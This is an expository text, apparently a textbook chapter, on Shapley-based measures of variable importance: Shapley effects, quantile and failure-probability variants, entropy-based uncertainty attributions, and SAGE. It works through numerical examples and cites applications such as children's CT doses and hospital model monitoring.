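Shapley effects are never negative, because learning another input can't reduce the variance that the known inputs explain. By efficiency, they sum to the output's total variance. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) points out that both properties still hold when inputs are dependent, even though the split into uncorrelated pieces does not.

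Statisticians had also tried to generalise that split, but Owen and Prieur found two problems with the resulting importance measures. They require a condition that fails when normal inputs have any correlation, or when some combinations of input values are impossible. They can also give negative importance to an input the model uses, ranking it below an input the model ignores. Shapley effects require only that the output has finite variance.

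For a linear model with normal inputs, Owen and Prieur derive what input i adds to any coalition S:

Cov(X_i, R | X_S)² / Var(X_i | X_S),

where R is the sum of the model's terms for all inputs outside S, including i. The contribution is large if X_i moves closely with the part of the output that is still unknown. In the example above, X1 adds 2²/1 = 4 if it arrives first and 0.75²/0.75 = 0.75 if it arrives second.

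With two inputs, the Shapley effect is always halfway between the two Sobol' indices, but with three or more correlated inputs it can lie outside them. Iooss and Prieur give the example of f(x) = x1 + x2·x3, where X1 and X3 are correlated. If all three inputs have variance 1 and the correlation is 0.7, X3 explains a variance of 0.49 alone and 0.51 when added last, but its Shapley effect is 0.58 because it explains more when added after X2 but before X1. Owen's bounds therefore can't replace the full calculation when inputs are correlated.

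Shapley effects divide all of the output's variance among the inputs, but as *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (2026) notes, each share combines the contributions of interaction and dependence without separating them. Even an input that the model doesn't use can receive credit if it is correlated with one that the model uses. This has led to alternatives such as proportional marginal effects.

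A Shapley effect also doesn't measure how much uncertainty would disappear if an engineer measured an input exactly. The first-order index is a better guide for choosing a single input to measure. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, measuring X1 would reduce the variance by 4 on average, although its Shapley effect is only 2.375. For the product of two inputs, measuring only one would not reduce the variance on average. Iooss and Prieur recommend Shapley effects for finding inputs that hardly matter, since an effect near zero rules out a significant contribution through either interaction or dependence.

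### Radiation doses from children's CT scans

Researchers who study whether CT scans in childhood cause cancer need to know how much radiation each organ absorbed. They can't measure this directly, so they calculate it with software from the patient's characteristics and the scanner's settings. Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues used records from French university hospitals to find which of the software's inputs account for most of the variance in the calculated dose (*Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, 2023). They wanted to identify the inputs whose uncertainty matters most for later estimates of cancer risk.

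The calculation adds up the dose from each one-centimetre slice between the start and end of the scanned area. The dose from a slice depends on several settings multiplied or divided by one another, so the inputs interact. They are also correlated: the start and end positions have a correlation of 0.79. For 4,681 head scans, the variance of the brain dose divided as follows:

| Input | Share of variance |
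|---|---|
| Tube current × time | 27.6% |
| Tube voltage | 23.9% |
| End of scanned area | 21.2% |
| Patient's age | 10.1% |
| Start of scanned area | 9.6% |
| Pitch (table movement per rotation) | 7.5% |
| Scanner model | 0.3% |
| Patient's sex | −0.2% |

The first three inputs account for over 70% of the variance. The negative share for sex comes from estimation error, since a true Shapley effect can't be below zero.

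The shares depend on which scans are in the data. The start position accounted for about half of the variance in brain dose for examinations that covered several areas of the body, but less than a tenth for head scans. Foucault and colleagues suggest that this is because the first group combines scans of very different body regions. The software was the same for both groups, but the start position varied differently. Likewise, halving the standard deviation of X1 in the three-feature example would reduce its Shapley effect from 4 to 1 without any change to the model. An input that never varies has an effect of zero, however strongly the output would respond to a change in it.

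### What the variance leaves out

Shapley effects don't show direction. The CT results identify tube current as important, but not whether more current raises or lowers the dose. In *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) point out that the variance payoff is the average of a squared payoff for single inputs:

v(S) = E[(f_S(X_S) − E[f(X)])²].

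Squaring removes the sign, so if the weight of X1 in the three-feature example were −2 instead of 2, X1's SHAP values would all change sign but its Shapley effect would still be 4.

Like SHAP values, Shapley effects do not depend on the true outcome, so the irrelevant X3 again ranks above X2, this time with four times the credit. Adding 100 to every prediction would make the model useless without changing any of its Shapley effects. This insensitivity to error is not a defect when the question is about a simulator's own output, as in the CT study.

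The variance also does not distinguish between high and low outputs. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps, 2021) considers f(x) = x1 − x2, with independent inputs that both follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Such inputs are usually small but occasionally very large. Each has a Shapley effect of 1, but unusually high outputs come mostly from large values of X1 and unusually low ones from large values of X2. This difference would matter a great deal to an insurer worried about extreme losses.

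### Dividing quantiles and failures instead

One solution is to replace the variance with a quantity that focuses on the part of the distribution that matters. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps use quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the output stays below 90% of the time. Just as the mean is the guess with the lowest expected squared error, the quantile at level α is the guess θ with the lowest expected value of this penalty:

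ψ_α(y, θ) = α(y − θ) if y > θ, and (1 − α)(θ − y) otherwise.

At α = 0.9, the penalty for guessing too low is nine times the penalty for guessing too high by the same amount. The payoff of S is the average penalty when all inputs outside S are known and the guess is the quantile given those inputs. This is the dual form of the variance game with this penalty in place of the squared error. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps chose this form because they could prove that adding an input never reduces the payoff, which they had not been able to prove for the other form.

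The quantile level can change the shares considerably. For f(x) = exp(x1 + x2), with independent normal inputs whose standard deviations are 1 and 2, the formula gives X1 45% of the total at the 10% quantile and 24% at the 90% quantile. The variance game gives X1 a single share of 32%.

For a linear model with normal inputs, however, the shares are the same at every level. They still differ from the variance shares because the payoff is proportional to a standard deviation, not a variance. In the three-feature example, they are about 67%, 9% and 24% for X1, X2 and X3, instead of 76%, 5% and 19%.

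Safety engineers usually care about whether the output exceeds a limit t, such as the height of a dyke. For this purpose, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2021) proposed target Shapley effects and tried them on a simple model of a river flood. Target Shapley effects use the same variance game but replace f(X) with a variable that is 1 if f(X) > t and 0 otherwise. If the output exceeds t with probability p, the variance to divide is p(1 − p).

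Suppose a system fails only if two independent components both break, and each breaks with probability 0.1. The system fails with probability 0.01, so the variance of the failure indicator is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Knowing the state of one component explains only 0.0009 of this variance, or about 9%. Most of the rest comes from the interaction between the components. The target Shapley effects split the variance equally, giving each component 0.00495.

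Target Shapley effects are hard to estimate because well-designed systems rarely fail. Simple random sampling takes about 100 million simulations to estimate a failure probability of one in a million to within 10%, according to the rule of thumb in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026). A single run of an industrial simulator can take days. Earlier methods also typically worked only with fewer than ten inputs.

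Monteiro and colleagues developed a method for larger numbers of correlated inputs that needs only one sample of failures. They rewrite the payoff for each set of inputs as a comparison between how often its values occur among failures and how often they occur overall. If the two distributions are the same, knowing these inputs doesn't help predict whether the system will fail, and the payoff is zero. The more the ratio between the distributions varies, the higher the payoff.

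### Attributing the uncertainty of a single prediction

None of these variants explains why a model is less sure about one case than another. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two independent features, X and Z, both uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome Y is normal with mean X and standard deviation Z. The best prediction of Y is X, so Z gets no credit in either the expectation game or the variance game, even though it determines how far Y is likely to fall from that prediction.

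To give Z credit, they build payoffs from entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. One of their payoffs is the average entropy of the model's predicted distribution for Y, given the features in S. Its Shapley values divide among the features the amount by which the entropy for this case is above or below the average over all cases. In the example, X gets 0 and Z gets 1 + ln(z), where z is Z's value in this case. At z = 0.1 this is about −1.30, because the outcome is unusually predictable, and at z = 0.9 it is about +0.89.

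Another of their payoffs uses the entropy of Y when only the features in S are known. Each feature then gets credit for how much it helps to narrow down the outcome, so X can get credit too, because a wider range of outcomes is plausible without it.

The attributions don't require the true outcomes of the cases they explain. Watson and colleagues contrast this with LossSHAP, which explains the model's loss on individual labelled cases. In online advertising, someone who sees an advertisement today may not buy the product until next week. An entropy-based attribution can show immediately which features are making the model less certain, for example because the audience has changed. However, it relies on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, or on a separate model of that uncertainty. If a model is confident but wrong, the attributions explain its confidence without revealing the error.

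When a model forecasts several quantities at once, its uncertainty can be explained for each quantity separately or for all of them jointly. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather forecast for noon and 1 p.m. A feature may affect how closely the two temperatures move together without changing the uncertainty about either one. Explaining each hour separately would give this feature no credit.

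Koenen and colleagues therefore define games at three levels: the uncertainty about each quantity alone, about each quantity given those before it, and about all of them together. A feature's value in the joint game is the sum of its values in the sequential games, so an analyst can see at which hours it affects the forecast. If the noon temperature tells us nothing more about the 1 p.m. temperature once all the features are known, the sequential games give the same values as the games that treat each hour separately.

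## The loss game: dividing a model's predictive performance (SAGE)

SHAP values and Shapley effects do not depend on the true outcome, so they cannot show whether a feature makes a model more accurate. The loss game uses the outcome by defining a coalition's payoff as how much its features reduce the loss compared with the average prediction. The Shapley values of this game are called LossSHAP values for a single labelled case and SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) values for the whole population.

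### One labelled case

Suppose the input x = (1, 2, −1) from the three-feature example has a true outcome of y = 4. The average prediction is 0, which has a squared loss of 16. The full model predicts 2, which has a squared loss of 4. Together, the features therefore reduce the loss by 12, which is the total to divide among them.

| Known features | Prediction | Loss | Loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|
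| none | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| X1 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| X2 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| X3 | −1 | 25 | −9 |
| X1, X2 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| X1, X3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| X2, X3 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 2 | 4 | 12 |

Adding X1 reduces the loss by 12 if it is added first, by 8 if it is added second after X2, by 16 if it is added second after X3, and by 12 if it is added last. X1 is first in a third of the orders, last in another third, second after X2 in a sixth, and second after X3 in a sixth, so its LossSHAP value is 12. The same calculation gives 6 for X2 and −6 for X3, and the three values sum to 12.

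The contributions vary even though the model has no interactions. X2 always raises the prediction by 1, but this reduces the squared error by 7 when the prediction starts 4 below the truth and by only 3 when it starts 2 below. Because the error is squared, the same step reduces the loss more when the remaining error is large.

X3 has a negative value because it moves the prediction away from the truth in this case. If x3 were +1 instead, with the same outcome, the model would predict exactly 4 and the LossSHAP values would be 8, 4 and 4. X3 would then get credit for matching the outcome by chance. Distinguishing useful features from lucky ones requires an average over many cases. The average of −6 and 4 is −1, which is also X3's value in the population.

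### From single cases to SAGE

The payoff for the population is the average of the payoffs for single cases. By the linearity axiom, a feature's SAGE value is therefore the average of its LossSHAP values, as Covert and colleagues point out. Signed SHAP values average to zero under conditional removal, but LossSHAP values do not, so SAGE needs no absolute values and its bars still add up to a stated total. The payoffs for the three-feature example are as follows:

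| Known features | Expected loss | Loss saved |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 0 |
| X1 | 2 | 4 |
| X2 | 5.25 | 0.75 |
| X3 | 7 | −1 |
| X1, X2 | 1.25 | 4.75 |
| X1, X3 | 3 | 3 |
| X2, X3 | 6.25 | −0.25 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 2.25 | 3.75 |

Adding X1 to any coalition reduces the loss by 4, adding X2 reduces it by 0.75, and adding X3 increases it by 1. The SAGE values are therefore 4, 0.75 and −1, and they sum to 6 − 2.25 = 3.75, the improvement over the average prediction. According to the description of the R package *xplainfi* (2026), which implements SAGE, the scores sum to the overall model loss, but that loss is the remaining 2.25, which is not divided among the features.

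The negative value of X3 means that the model would predict better without it. Dropping the X3 term would cut the expected loss from 2.25 to 1.25. The loss game ranks X3 last, whereas both of the other games rank it above X2 because the model relies on it more.

A feature with a negative value can still be informative, however. If the model gave X2 a weight of −0.5 instead of 0.5, the SAGE value of X2 would be −1.25, although X2 would carry as much information about the outcome as before. The problem would be how the model uses X2, so the remedy would be to retrain the model rather than delete the feature.

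*Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data* (2021) interprets a positive SAGE value as a sign that including the feature reduces the expected loss. This holds on average over the coalitions that the feature might join. For example, if two features are exact copies, both can have positive values even though removing either one alone would not increase the loss.

### Averaging predictions or averaging losses

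SAGE averages the predictions over the missing features and then computes the loss of this average. The reverse order gives a different game. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* writes the payoff this way, as the average of the losses of the individual predictions obtained by filling in the missing features with random values.

In the three-feature example, the reverse order gives values of 8, 1 and 0 instead of 4, 0.75 and −1. The total is now 9 because the starting loss is higher. With no features known, the model effectively gives each person the prediction of a randomly chosen stranger, which has an expected loss of 11.25, compared with 6 for always guessing the average. X3 gets 0 because a stranger's X3 raises the expected loss exactly as much as the person's own, so its value no longer shows the harm that SAGE detects.

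The common permutation test has the same limitation. It shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the loss rises, but shuffling X3 would leave the loss at 2.25.

*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) also averages losses, and makes the true outcome a player alongside the features. The total for one case is its loss minus the model's average loss. For x = (1, 2, −1) and y = 4, this is 4 − 2.25 = 1.75, compared with 12 for LossSHAP. Basu's game explains why the model did worse on this case than on average, and can attribute part of the extra loss to an unusual outcome.

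### What the loss function changes

SAGE users also have to choose a loss, and this choice can change the sign of a feature's value. Suppose a classifier uses one feature to predict which of two equally common outcomes will occur. Without the feature, it gives each outcome a probability of 50%. With the feature, it gives the true outcome a probability of 90% in four cases out of five, but only 1% in the fifth.

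Under squared error, the feature reduces the expected loss from 0.25 to 0.20, so its SAGE value is positive. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true outcome. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does. Under cross-entropy, the same feature in the same model raises the expected loss from 0.69 to 1.01, so its SAGE value is negative. Both results are correct, because a feature that usually helps but occasionally leads to a confident error is useful in some applications and dangerous in others.

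Cross-entropy also connects SAGE to information theory. Suppose that the classifier is optimal, so that its output is the true conditional probability p(y | x). Averaging this over the missing features, given the known ones, produces p(y | x_S), which is the best possible prediction from the known features alone. The expected loss is then

E[−log p(Y | X_S)] = H(Y | X_S),

the entropy of Y that remains once the features in S are known. With no features it is H(Y), so the payoff is

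v(S) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_S) = I(Y; X_S).

This is the mutual information between the outcome Y and the known features, or how much knowing them reduces uncertainty about Y. Adding feature i to S increases the payoff by I(Y; X_i | X_S), the information about Y that feature i provides beyond S. This increase is never negative, so an optimal classifier has no negative SAGE values. For an optimal model under squared error, the payoff is the variance of E[Y | X_S] and the SAGE values equal the Shapley effects.

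Two small examples show how the Shapley value treats this information. In the first, the outcome is a fair coin flip, and both features record the result. In the second, each feature is a separate coin flip, and the outcome is whether the two flips differ. Both outcomes contain one bit of information, and the features together reveal all of it:

| | Each feature alone | Each feature when added last | SAGE value of each |
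|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Two flips compared | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |

Methods that only add or only remove one feature at a time would miss one of the two cases, as in the glove market. SAGE credits the features in both cases but gives them the same values, so its values can't be used to tell whether features duplicate or complement each other.

Methods that remove one feature at a time can also give an interaction too much weight. The Interpretable Machine Learning lecture slides *Shapley Additive Global Importance (SAGE)* use the outcome Y = X1·X2 + X3 + noise, where each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Under squared error, shuffling any of the three features raises the loss by 2, so the permutation test ranks them equally. But X1 and X2 contribute only through their product, which explains as much of the outcome as X3 does. SAGE gives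 0.5 each to X1 and X2, and 1 to X3.

The link to the best possible prediction does not hold for every loss. Suppose that insurance claims are 0 for 80% of customers and 10 for the rest, and that one feature reveals which customers will claim. Under absolute error, the best constant prediction is the median, 0, with an expected loss of 2. The loss game instead starts from the average prediction, 2, which has an expected loss of 3.2. The feature therefore receives 3.2, although it reduces the loss by only 2 compared with the best constant. Covert and colleagues show that this problem does not arise with strictly proper scoring rules, such as cross-entropy, for which only the true probabilities minimize the expected loss.

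### Training data and new data

SAGE values depend on the data the analyst uses to measure the loss. Models fit their training data better than new data, and a feature that a model uses only because of a chance pattern in the training data will look useful when the loss is measured on that same data.

Suppose the weights 2, 0.5 and 1 in the three-feature example came from an ordinary least-squares regression on a small sample, in which the features happened to be uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. The regression gave X3 a weight of 1 because X3 moved with the outcome in that sample. On this training data, the SAGE values are 4, 0.25 and 1, so X3 appears four times as valuable as X2. On new data, the values are 4, 0.75 and −1.

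The training values are the same as the model's Shapley effects, so the labels contribute nothing here. Covert and colleagues computed SAGE values on held-out test data. Comparing the values on training and new data is useful for debugging, since the model has probably overfit to a feature whose value is high on the training data and negative on new data.

### A given model or the best possible one

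SAGE measures how much predictive power a particular model gets from its features. A hospital deciding which measurements to collect may prefer to know how much any model could get from them. Covert and colleagues call the second quantity universal predictive power and define its payoff as

v(S) = (lowest loss of any constant guess) − (lowest loss of any model that uses only X_S).

In the three-feature example, the best model is 2x1 + x2, so the attainable values are 4, 1 and 0:

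| | X1 | X2 | X3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, training data | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 5.25 |
| SAGE, new data | 4 | 0.75 | −1 | 3.75 |
| Attainable | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Attainable values are never negative, because the best model need not use a feature that doesn't help. SAGE needs only one trained model, whereas the attainable payoff of each subset requires a new model or a separate estimate. The two games agree if the model is optimal and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) states a more practical version for squared error: as a fitted model approaches the optimal one, its SAGE values with conditional removal approach the attainable values.

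The attainable game is older than SAGE. Shapley Net Effects, which Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin proposed in 2001, fits a linear regression to every subset of the features and divides the predictive performance among them. With 20 features, this takes more than a million regressions. It also gives no credit for relationships that a linear model can't represent. If the outcome is the product of two independent features with mean 0, no linear model of them predicts better than a constant, so both features get a value of zero.

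*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) removed both restrictions. Its Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM) allows any kind of model and many performance metrics. To estimate it, Williamson and Feng draw a random sample of feature subsets, train a flexible model on each, and calculate the Shapley values that best fit the results.

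They tried it on the records of 4,000 intensive-care patients, using 37 features to predict death in hospital. Covering every subset would have required training more than 100 billion models, but their procedure needed only 119 distinct subsets and took two hours. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. A summary of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's level of consciousness, had the highest estimated importance, but the confidence intervals were wide.

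Williamson and Feng ran the analysis twice, once with boosted trees and once with neural networks. The two SPVIM rankings had a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.37 for rankings by mean absolute SHAP. They conclude that SHAP is a poor proxy for importance in the population. That conclusion is fair, but the lower correlation does not necessarily mean SHAP is wrong, because two models can make similar predictions while relying on different features. They did not include SAGE in the comparison.

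Attainable performance does not measure cause and effect either. In one of their simulations, a feature that played no part in generating the outcome had a true SPVIM of about 0.04, because it had a correlation of 0.7 with a feature that did. That second feature had a true SPVIM of 0.19.

### The 2020 experiments

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on five datasets: a bank's telephone marketing campaign, demand for rental bikes, credit quality, breast cancer subtypes, and MNIST, images of handwritten digits in which each pixel is a feature. They reasoned that if importance scores reflect predictive power, the total score of a subset of features should track how well a model can predict from it. For each dataset they drew between 1,500 and 5,000 random subsets, retrained a model on each, and calculated the correlation between the models' performance and the total scores of their features.

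SAGE was compared with four simpler methods: permuting a feature's values (the permutation test), replacing the feature with its mean, retraining the model without it (feature ablation), and training a model on it alone (univariate predictors).

| Dataset | Features | SAGE | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 16 | 0.9937 | 0.9918, permutation test |
| Bike demand | 12 | 0.9815 | 0.9798, permutation test and mean replacement |
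| Credit quality | 20 | 0.9565 | 0.9571, permutation test |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 0.8611 | 0.8718, univariate predictors |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.4868 | 0.4865, univariate predictors |

SAGE came first on three datasets and a close second on the other two. But the permutation test scored within about 0.003 of SAGE on every dataset, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer SAGE to that simpler method. Feature ablation did worst, with a correlation of −0.45 on MNIST, where removing one pixel makes almost no difference to a retrained model.

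The low figures for MNIST probably reflect a limit of any additive score. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so the second adds less than the first, and a sum of fixed scores can't represent this. The test is also slightly indirect, because it compares the scores with the performance of retrained models, which is the attainable payoff, while SAGE divides the performance of one given model. The experiments also used marginal removal, although Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional removal.

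On MNIST they also retrained models on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. SAGE was best at finding important pixels, and univariate predictors were best at finding unimportant ones. But SAGE can be a poor way to choose features when some are redundant. Suppose two copies of a feature carry the same one bit of information about the outcome, and a third, independent feature adds 0.4 bits. The SAGE values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so picking the top two selects both copies and gets one bit, while one copy and the third feature would provide 1.4 bits.

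The 50 genes in the breast cancer data included some with known links to the disease and others chosen at random, so the SAGE values could be checked against medical knowledge. The genes with the highest values had known links, and BRCA1 and BRCA2 also ranked high.

### Finding corrupted features

Data errors often leave a model running but make it less accurate. Suppose a software update reverses the sign of X1 in the three-feature example. The model's predictions are as spread out as before, so the Shapley effect of X1 stays at 4 and its mean absolute SHAP value stays at 1.60. But its SAGE value falls from 4 to −12, while the SAGE values of X2 and X3 do not change.

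Covert and colleagues tried a similar test with the bank marketing data. They created three faulty test sets, shifting every month forward by one in the first and converting call durations from minutes to seconds in the second and to hours in the third. The model was less accurate on all three. Comparing the SAGE values with those from intact validation data pointed to the corrupted feature each time. The conditions favoured SAGE, since each test set had only one faulty feature and intact data were available for comparison.

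*Explainable AI for Trees* had already used the loss on individual cases to monitor a model over time. The model uses 2,185 features to predict how long a hospital procedure will take, so that the hospital can plan its operating rooms. Lundberg and colleagues had four years of data covering 147,000 procedures. They trained the model on the first year and simulated deployment over the next three, plotting how much each feature raised or lowered the loss. Their sign convention is the opposite of SAGE's, so a negative value means the feature helps.

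Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The model's overall loss showed no sign of the error, because these rooms handle only a small fraction of the procedures, but the plot for room 6 moved clearly from negative to positive at the swap. Monitoring only the inputs could also miss such an error, since swapping two rooms that are used equally often does not change how often each label appears.

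The plots also revealed two problems that nobody had planted. Early in the deployment period, the loss from the general anaesthesia feature rose sharply for a short time because a broken link in one hospital's record system had left the type of anaesthesia blank. The other problem developed slowly. A feature marking procedures for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, at first made predictions more accurate but was making them worse by the end. The data were correct, but new catheters and changes in staffing had made these procedures shorter, so the model was now overestimating their length.

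These discoveries are stronger evidence than the planted error, because hospital staff and records confirmed the causes. But Lundberg and colleagues made them by looking back over complete data. In live use, someone would have to watch thousands of plots, some of which would jump by chance. The method also can't be used until the true outcome is known, which takes hours for a model that predicts the length of an operation but could take years for one that predicts whether a cancer will return.

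Some models keep learning after deployment, so the importance of their features can change along with the data. *iSAGE* (2023) adapts SAGE to this setting by updating the values incrementally as new cases arrive.

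## How the three attributions are related

The table below shows the results for the three-feature example, where Y = 2X1 + X2 + noise and the model is f(x) = 2x1 + 0.5x2 + x3.

| Attribution | X1 | X2 | X3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values at x = (1, 2, −1) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Shapley effects | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 5.25 |
| SAGE values | 4 | 0.75 | −1 | 3.75 |

When the loss is squared error and features are removed conditionally, simple formulas connect the three attributions. They give the Shapley effects from the SHAP values for a whole population, and the SAGE values from those same SHAP values and the true outcomes.

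### Shapley effects as SAGE values with a different label

The formulas rest on one property of conditional removal. Write f for f(X) and f_S for f_S(X_S). Among cases that share the known values, the remainder f − f_S averages to zero, so it is uncorrelated with f_S and with anything else that depends only on the features in S. This means that

Cov(f, f_S) = Var(f_S).

Now suppose we play the loss game with the model's own output f(X) in place of the true outcome Y. With no features known, the prediction is E[f] and the expected loss is Var(f). With the features in S known, the loss is E[(f − f_S)²], the variance of the remainder. Since f_S and the remainder are uncorrelated, their variances add up to Var(f), and the payoff is

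Var(f) − E[(f − f_S)²] = Var(f_S).

If a model's predictions were always exactly right, its SAGE payoff would equal the payoff of the variance game. Its SAGE values would then be its Shapley effects, as Covert and colleagues note in a supplement to the SAGE paper.

*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) derives the same result and suggests replacing the squared error with other losses, such as cross-entropy for classifiers. With cross-entropy, the payoff is the mutual information between the known features and a label drawn at random from the probabilities the classifier predicts for each case. This extends Shapley effects to models that choose between several classes, whose output has no single variance.

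### What the residual adds

With the true outcome back in place, the loss payoff is E[(Y − μ)²] − E[(Y − f_S)²], where μ is the average prediction. Writing Y − f_S as (Y − μ) − (f_S − μ) and multiplying out the square gives

loss payoff = 2 Cov(Y, f_S) − Var(f_S).

This step uses the fact that f_S also averages to μ under conditional removal. Next, we split Y into the prediction f and the residual Y − f. The covariance of f with f_S is Var(f_S), which again requires conditional removal, so

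loss payoff = Var(f_S) + 2 Cov(Y − f, f_S).

The first term is the variance payoff, and the second depends on the model's errors. In the three-feature example, the residual is 0.5X2 − X3 + noise. If only X2 is known, the restricted prediction is 0.5X2. Its variance is 0.25 and its covariance with the residual is 0.25, so the loss payoff is 0.25 + 2(0.25) = 0.75. If only X3 is known, the variance is 1 and the covariance is −1, so the loss payoff is 1 + 2(−1) = −1. For X1, the covariance is zero, so the variance and loss payoffs are both 4.

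For a linear model whose independent features have variance 1, this simplifies further. If a feature has weight w in the model and weight b in the outcome, its Shapley effect is w² and its SAGE value is

w² + 2w(b − w) = b² − (b − w)².

The SAGE value is highest when the model has the right weight and negative if the weight has the wrong sign or is more than twice as large as it should be. The Shapley effect keeps growing with the weight.

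The formula also shows that SAGE values cannot reveal a constant error in the predictions. Adding a constant to every prediction does not change the covariances or variances, so a model whose predictions are all 100 too high has the same SAGE values as one without that error. The loss game starts from the average prediction, which is also 100 too high. In the three-feature example, the starting loss would rise from 6 to 10,006 and the final loss from 2.25 to 10,002.25, so the difference would still be 3.75. An analyst would have to look at the loss itself to notice the problem.

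### From SHAP values to both global attributions

Replacing Var(f_S) with Cov(f_S, f), which conditional removal allows, turns both payoffs into covariances with f_S:

variance payoff = Cov(f_S, f), and loss payoff = Cov(f_S, 2Y − f).

A feature's SHAP value is a weighted sum of restricted predictions, with the same weights for every input. Its Shapley effect and its SAGE value apply these weights to the payoffs. Since the covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances,

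Shapley effect of feature i = Cov(SHAP_i(X), f(X)),

SAGE value of feature i = Cov(SHAP_i(X), 2Y − f(X)).

In the three-feature example, the SHAP values are 2X1, 0.5X2 and X3, and 2Y − f is 2X1 + 1.5X2 − X3 plus twice the noise. The covariances of the SHAP values with 2Y − f are 4, 0.75 and −1, which are the SAGE values in the table.

*Regional Explanations* (2026) argues that Shapley effects have a clear meaning as percentages of the output's variance, while it is less clear what SHAP values estimate. The first formula gives SHAP values a similar meaning. SHAP values average zero under conditional removal, so the covariance is the average of SHAP_i × (f − μ). For each case, these products add up across features to (f − μ)², the squared distance of the prediction from the average. At x = (1, 2, −1), where the prediction is 2 and the average is 0, the products are 4, 2 and −2. Averaging each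 feature's product over the population gives its Shapley effect.

The second formula also holds for individual cases if the model is additive and the features are independent. If the average prediction is also 0, a feature's LossSHAP value is its SHAP value times 2y − f(x). For the input above, with a true outcome of 4, the multiplier is 8 − 2 = 6, so SHAP values of 2, 1 and −1 give the LossSHAP values of 12, 6 and −6 calculated earlier.

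When features interact, however, different ways of dividing a single case's payoff among the features can disagree, even though they all average to the same Shapley effects. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) uses the squared payoff introduced earlier, (f_S − μ)². *Improving KernelSHAP* instead uses the loss between the restricted and full predictions for each case. For example, if f(x) = x1 + x1·x2 and the features are independent standard normals, the full prediction at x = (1, −1) is 0, and the prediction from X1 alone is 1.

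| Way of dividing one case | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value × (f − μ) | 0 | 0 |
| Squared local payoff | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Loss against the full prediction | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Population average of all three | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley effects do not determine which of these is the right explanation for a single case. The sign convention can also vary. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) explains the remaining variance, so a feature that reduces it gets a negative value.

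### Why the variance of SHAP values is a different measure

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) summarises SHAP values more simply, using their mean square as a measure of global importance. Since SHAP values have mean zero under conditional removal, their mean square is their variance, which is easy to mistake for the Shapley effect.

For the product f(x) = x1·x2 with independent standard normal features, the variance of a feature's SHAP value differs from its Shapley effect. Each feature's SHAP value is half the prediction, x1·x2/2. The prediction has a variance of 1, so each SHAP value has a variance of 1/4, while each Shapley effect is 1/2. The variances of the two SHAP values add up to only half the variance of the prediction.

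The other half comes from the covariance between the SHAP values. Because f − μ is the sum of all the SHAP values,

Cov(SHAP_i, f) = Var(SHAP_i) + the sum of Cov(SHAP_i, SHAP_j) over all other features j.

In the product, both features have the same SHAP value, so their covariance is also 1/4, and 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

For independent features, the results of Fumagalli and colleagues imply that an interaction between k features with variance σ² contributes σ²/k² to the variance of each feature's SHAP value, because each SHAP value contains 1/k of the interaction term. The Shapley effect instead gives each feature σ²/k. Squared SHAP values therefore understate the importance of features that act mainly through interactions, which can change the ranking. For f(x) = x1·x2 + 0.6x3, the Shapley effects are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.36, but the variances of the SHAP values are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.36, so x3 moves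 from last place to first.

Correlation can also make the two measures differ, even in a linear model. Suppose that f(x) = 2x1 and that X2, which the model does not use, has a correlation of 0.8 with X1. If both have variance 1, the SHAP values are 2x1 − 0.8x2 and 0.8x2. Their mean squares are 2.08 and 0.64, which add up to 2.72, but the output has a variance of 4. The Shapley effects are 2.72 and 1.28, which add up to 4.

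### When the variance and loss attributions agree

Subtracting one covariance formula from the other gives the exact difference between the two global attributions:

SAGE value of i − Shapley effect of i = 2 Cov(SHAP_i(X), Y − f(X)).

For the optimal model, E[Y | X], the residual is uncorrelated with every function of the features, so the difference is zero. The two games have the same payoffs whenever the residual is uncorrelated with every restricted prediction. A model can meet this condition without being optimal, so Covert and colleagues are too strict when they describe the optimal model as the only case, under squared error, in which the two sets of values coincide.

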